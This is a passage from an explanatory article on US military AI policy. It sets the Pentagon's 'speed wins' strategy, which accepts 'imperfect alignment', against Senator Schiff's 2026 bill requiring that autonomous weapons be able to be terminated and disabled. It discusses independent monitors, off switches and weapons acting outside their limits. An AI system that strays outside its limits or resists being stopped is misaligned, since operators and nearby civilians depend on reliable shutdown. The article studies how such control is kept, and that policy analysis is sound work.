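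Hegseth told program managers to insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for outside companies to replace a part without the main contractor's help. This order could help the Pentagon follow the principle, because modular designs make it easier to add an independent monitor of the kind Medin described, or to cut off the tracking software while leaving the flight controls alone. The memorandum says the order is meant to make replacement faster, but the board also recommended isolation in 2019.

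### The case for speed

The department starts from the claim that military AI is a race. Commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's software may face an enemy using this month's. The memorandum concludes that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth repeated the point in a speech at SpaceX that January, complaining of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". In September 2026 he announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

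This argument is partly about safety as well as winning. The strategy proposes to give operators AI, collect their comments within days and correct the faults, so that "failure accelerates learning and improvement". Field trials do find faults that a laboratory misses, because they include situations nobody thought to test, such as the truck towing a boat. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation for fighting AI-equipped enemies. Engineers could use it to simulate encounters between rival drones, though they would still have to guess how the enemy's software behaves.

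The weak point is the phrase "imperfect alignment", which the memorandum doesn't define. In AI research, alignment usually means how closely a system's behavior matches what people intended. Accepting more misalignment means accepting more unintended behavior, which is the trigger for the shut-off clause. An army that fields AI sooner and tests it less therefore has a greater need for a reliable way to stop it. The strategy could have openly relaxed some tests before fielding and required a proven way to stop the system afterward, but it mentions only relaxing the tests.

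The department previously held that care and speed support each other. According to GAO, the Pathway argued that Responsible AI creates trust, which overcomes hesitancy and speeds up adoption. GAO agrees. A pilot, for example, will hand over the controls more readily to software that is easy to switch off. The argument is persuasive where troops can choose whether to use a system, but less so where a commander orders them to use it or where the off switch adds months to a project.

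### The case for binding rules

Critics doubt that the department will follow the principle when it is inconvenient, because the department can waive or forget it. AI researchers and international organizations have long asked for strict regulation of AI weapons, arguing that unpredictable systems with little human control could endanger soldiers and civilians and quickly escalate a war. On June 8, 2026, US Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), which would turn part of the department's own policy into law.

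The bill would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", less than three weeks before the present administration took office. Fixing the date would close the loophole in Directive 3000.09. A secretary could rewrite the principles after giving the public 30 days' notice, but weapons would still have to meet the January 2025 version. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive the requirement because it would be statutory.

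Much of the bill follows the directive, with a few words changed. Under the directive, a weapon that can't keep to its limits must end the attack or get further input from its operator. Under the bill, it must "terminate the engagement until additional human operator and commander evaluation is completed", so operator input alone would no longer be enough for it to continue. The bill also requires clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions", while the directive covers only activating and deactivating "system functions". The operator would get real-time or near-real-time feedback on the system's status, and the department would have to monitor each system continuously, as far as possible.

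These changes could leave a ship undefended during an attack. It may have only seconds to respond to a dozen missiles, but a defensive gun that strayed outside its limits would have to stop firing until a commander had studied the problem. The directive's version would let the operator allow the gun to continue firing. The bill's rule is better for the armed drone at the fence, where a pause does little harm. A single rule for both weapons will be too strict for one or too loose for the other, the same difficulty that led NATO to write "such as".

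The directive's clause on lost communications bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets for themselves when the radio link fails, and the bill extends this to fully autonomous weapons. The bill still allows attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator selected beforehand. Armed forces want autonomy largely because enemies jam radios, so this exception preserves some of it when they need it most. A drone that lost its link could go on hunting a particular model of tank if someone had chosen that model before the jamming began.

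Even this bill is narrower than the governable principle. It covers only weapons, so it wouldn't apply to the unarmed patrol drone or a faulty supply program. It defines "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that nobody meant to target, which leaves out a drone that only frightens the troops across the border. Its clause on operators' controls, like all six wordings of the principle, sets no time limit for a stop to take effect, so an eight-second recall would satisfy it.

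Shanahan defended broad wording in 2020 by arguing that specific restrictions go out of date. That objection is stronger against a statute, which Congress may take years to amend, than against a memo. Schiff's bill avoids part of the problem because it names no technology and mostly describes what operators must be able to do. The ability to disable a weapon will still be worth requiring after its software has changed substantially.

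The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it. The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.
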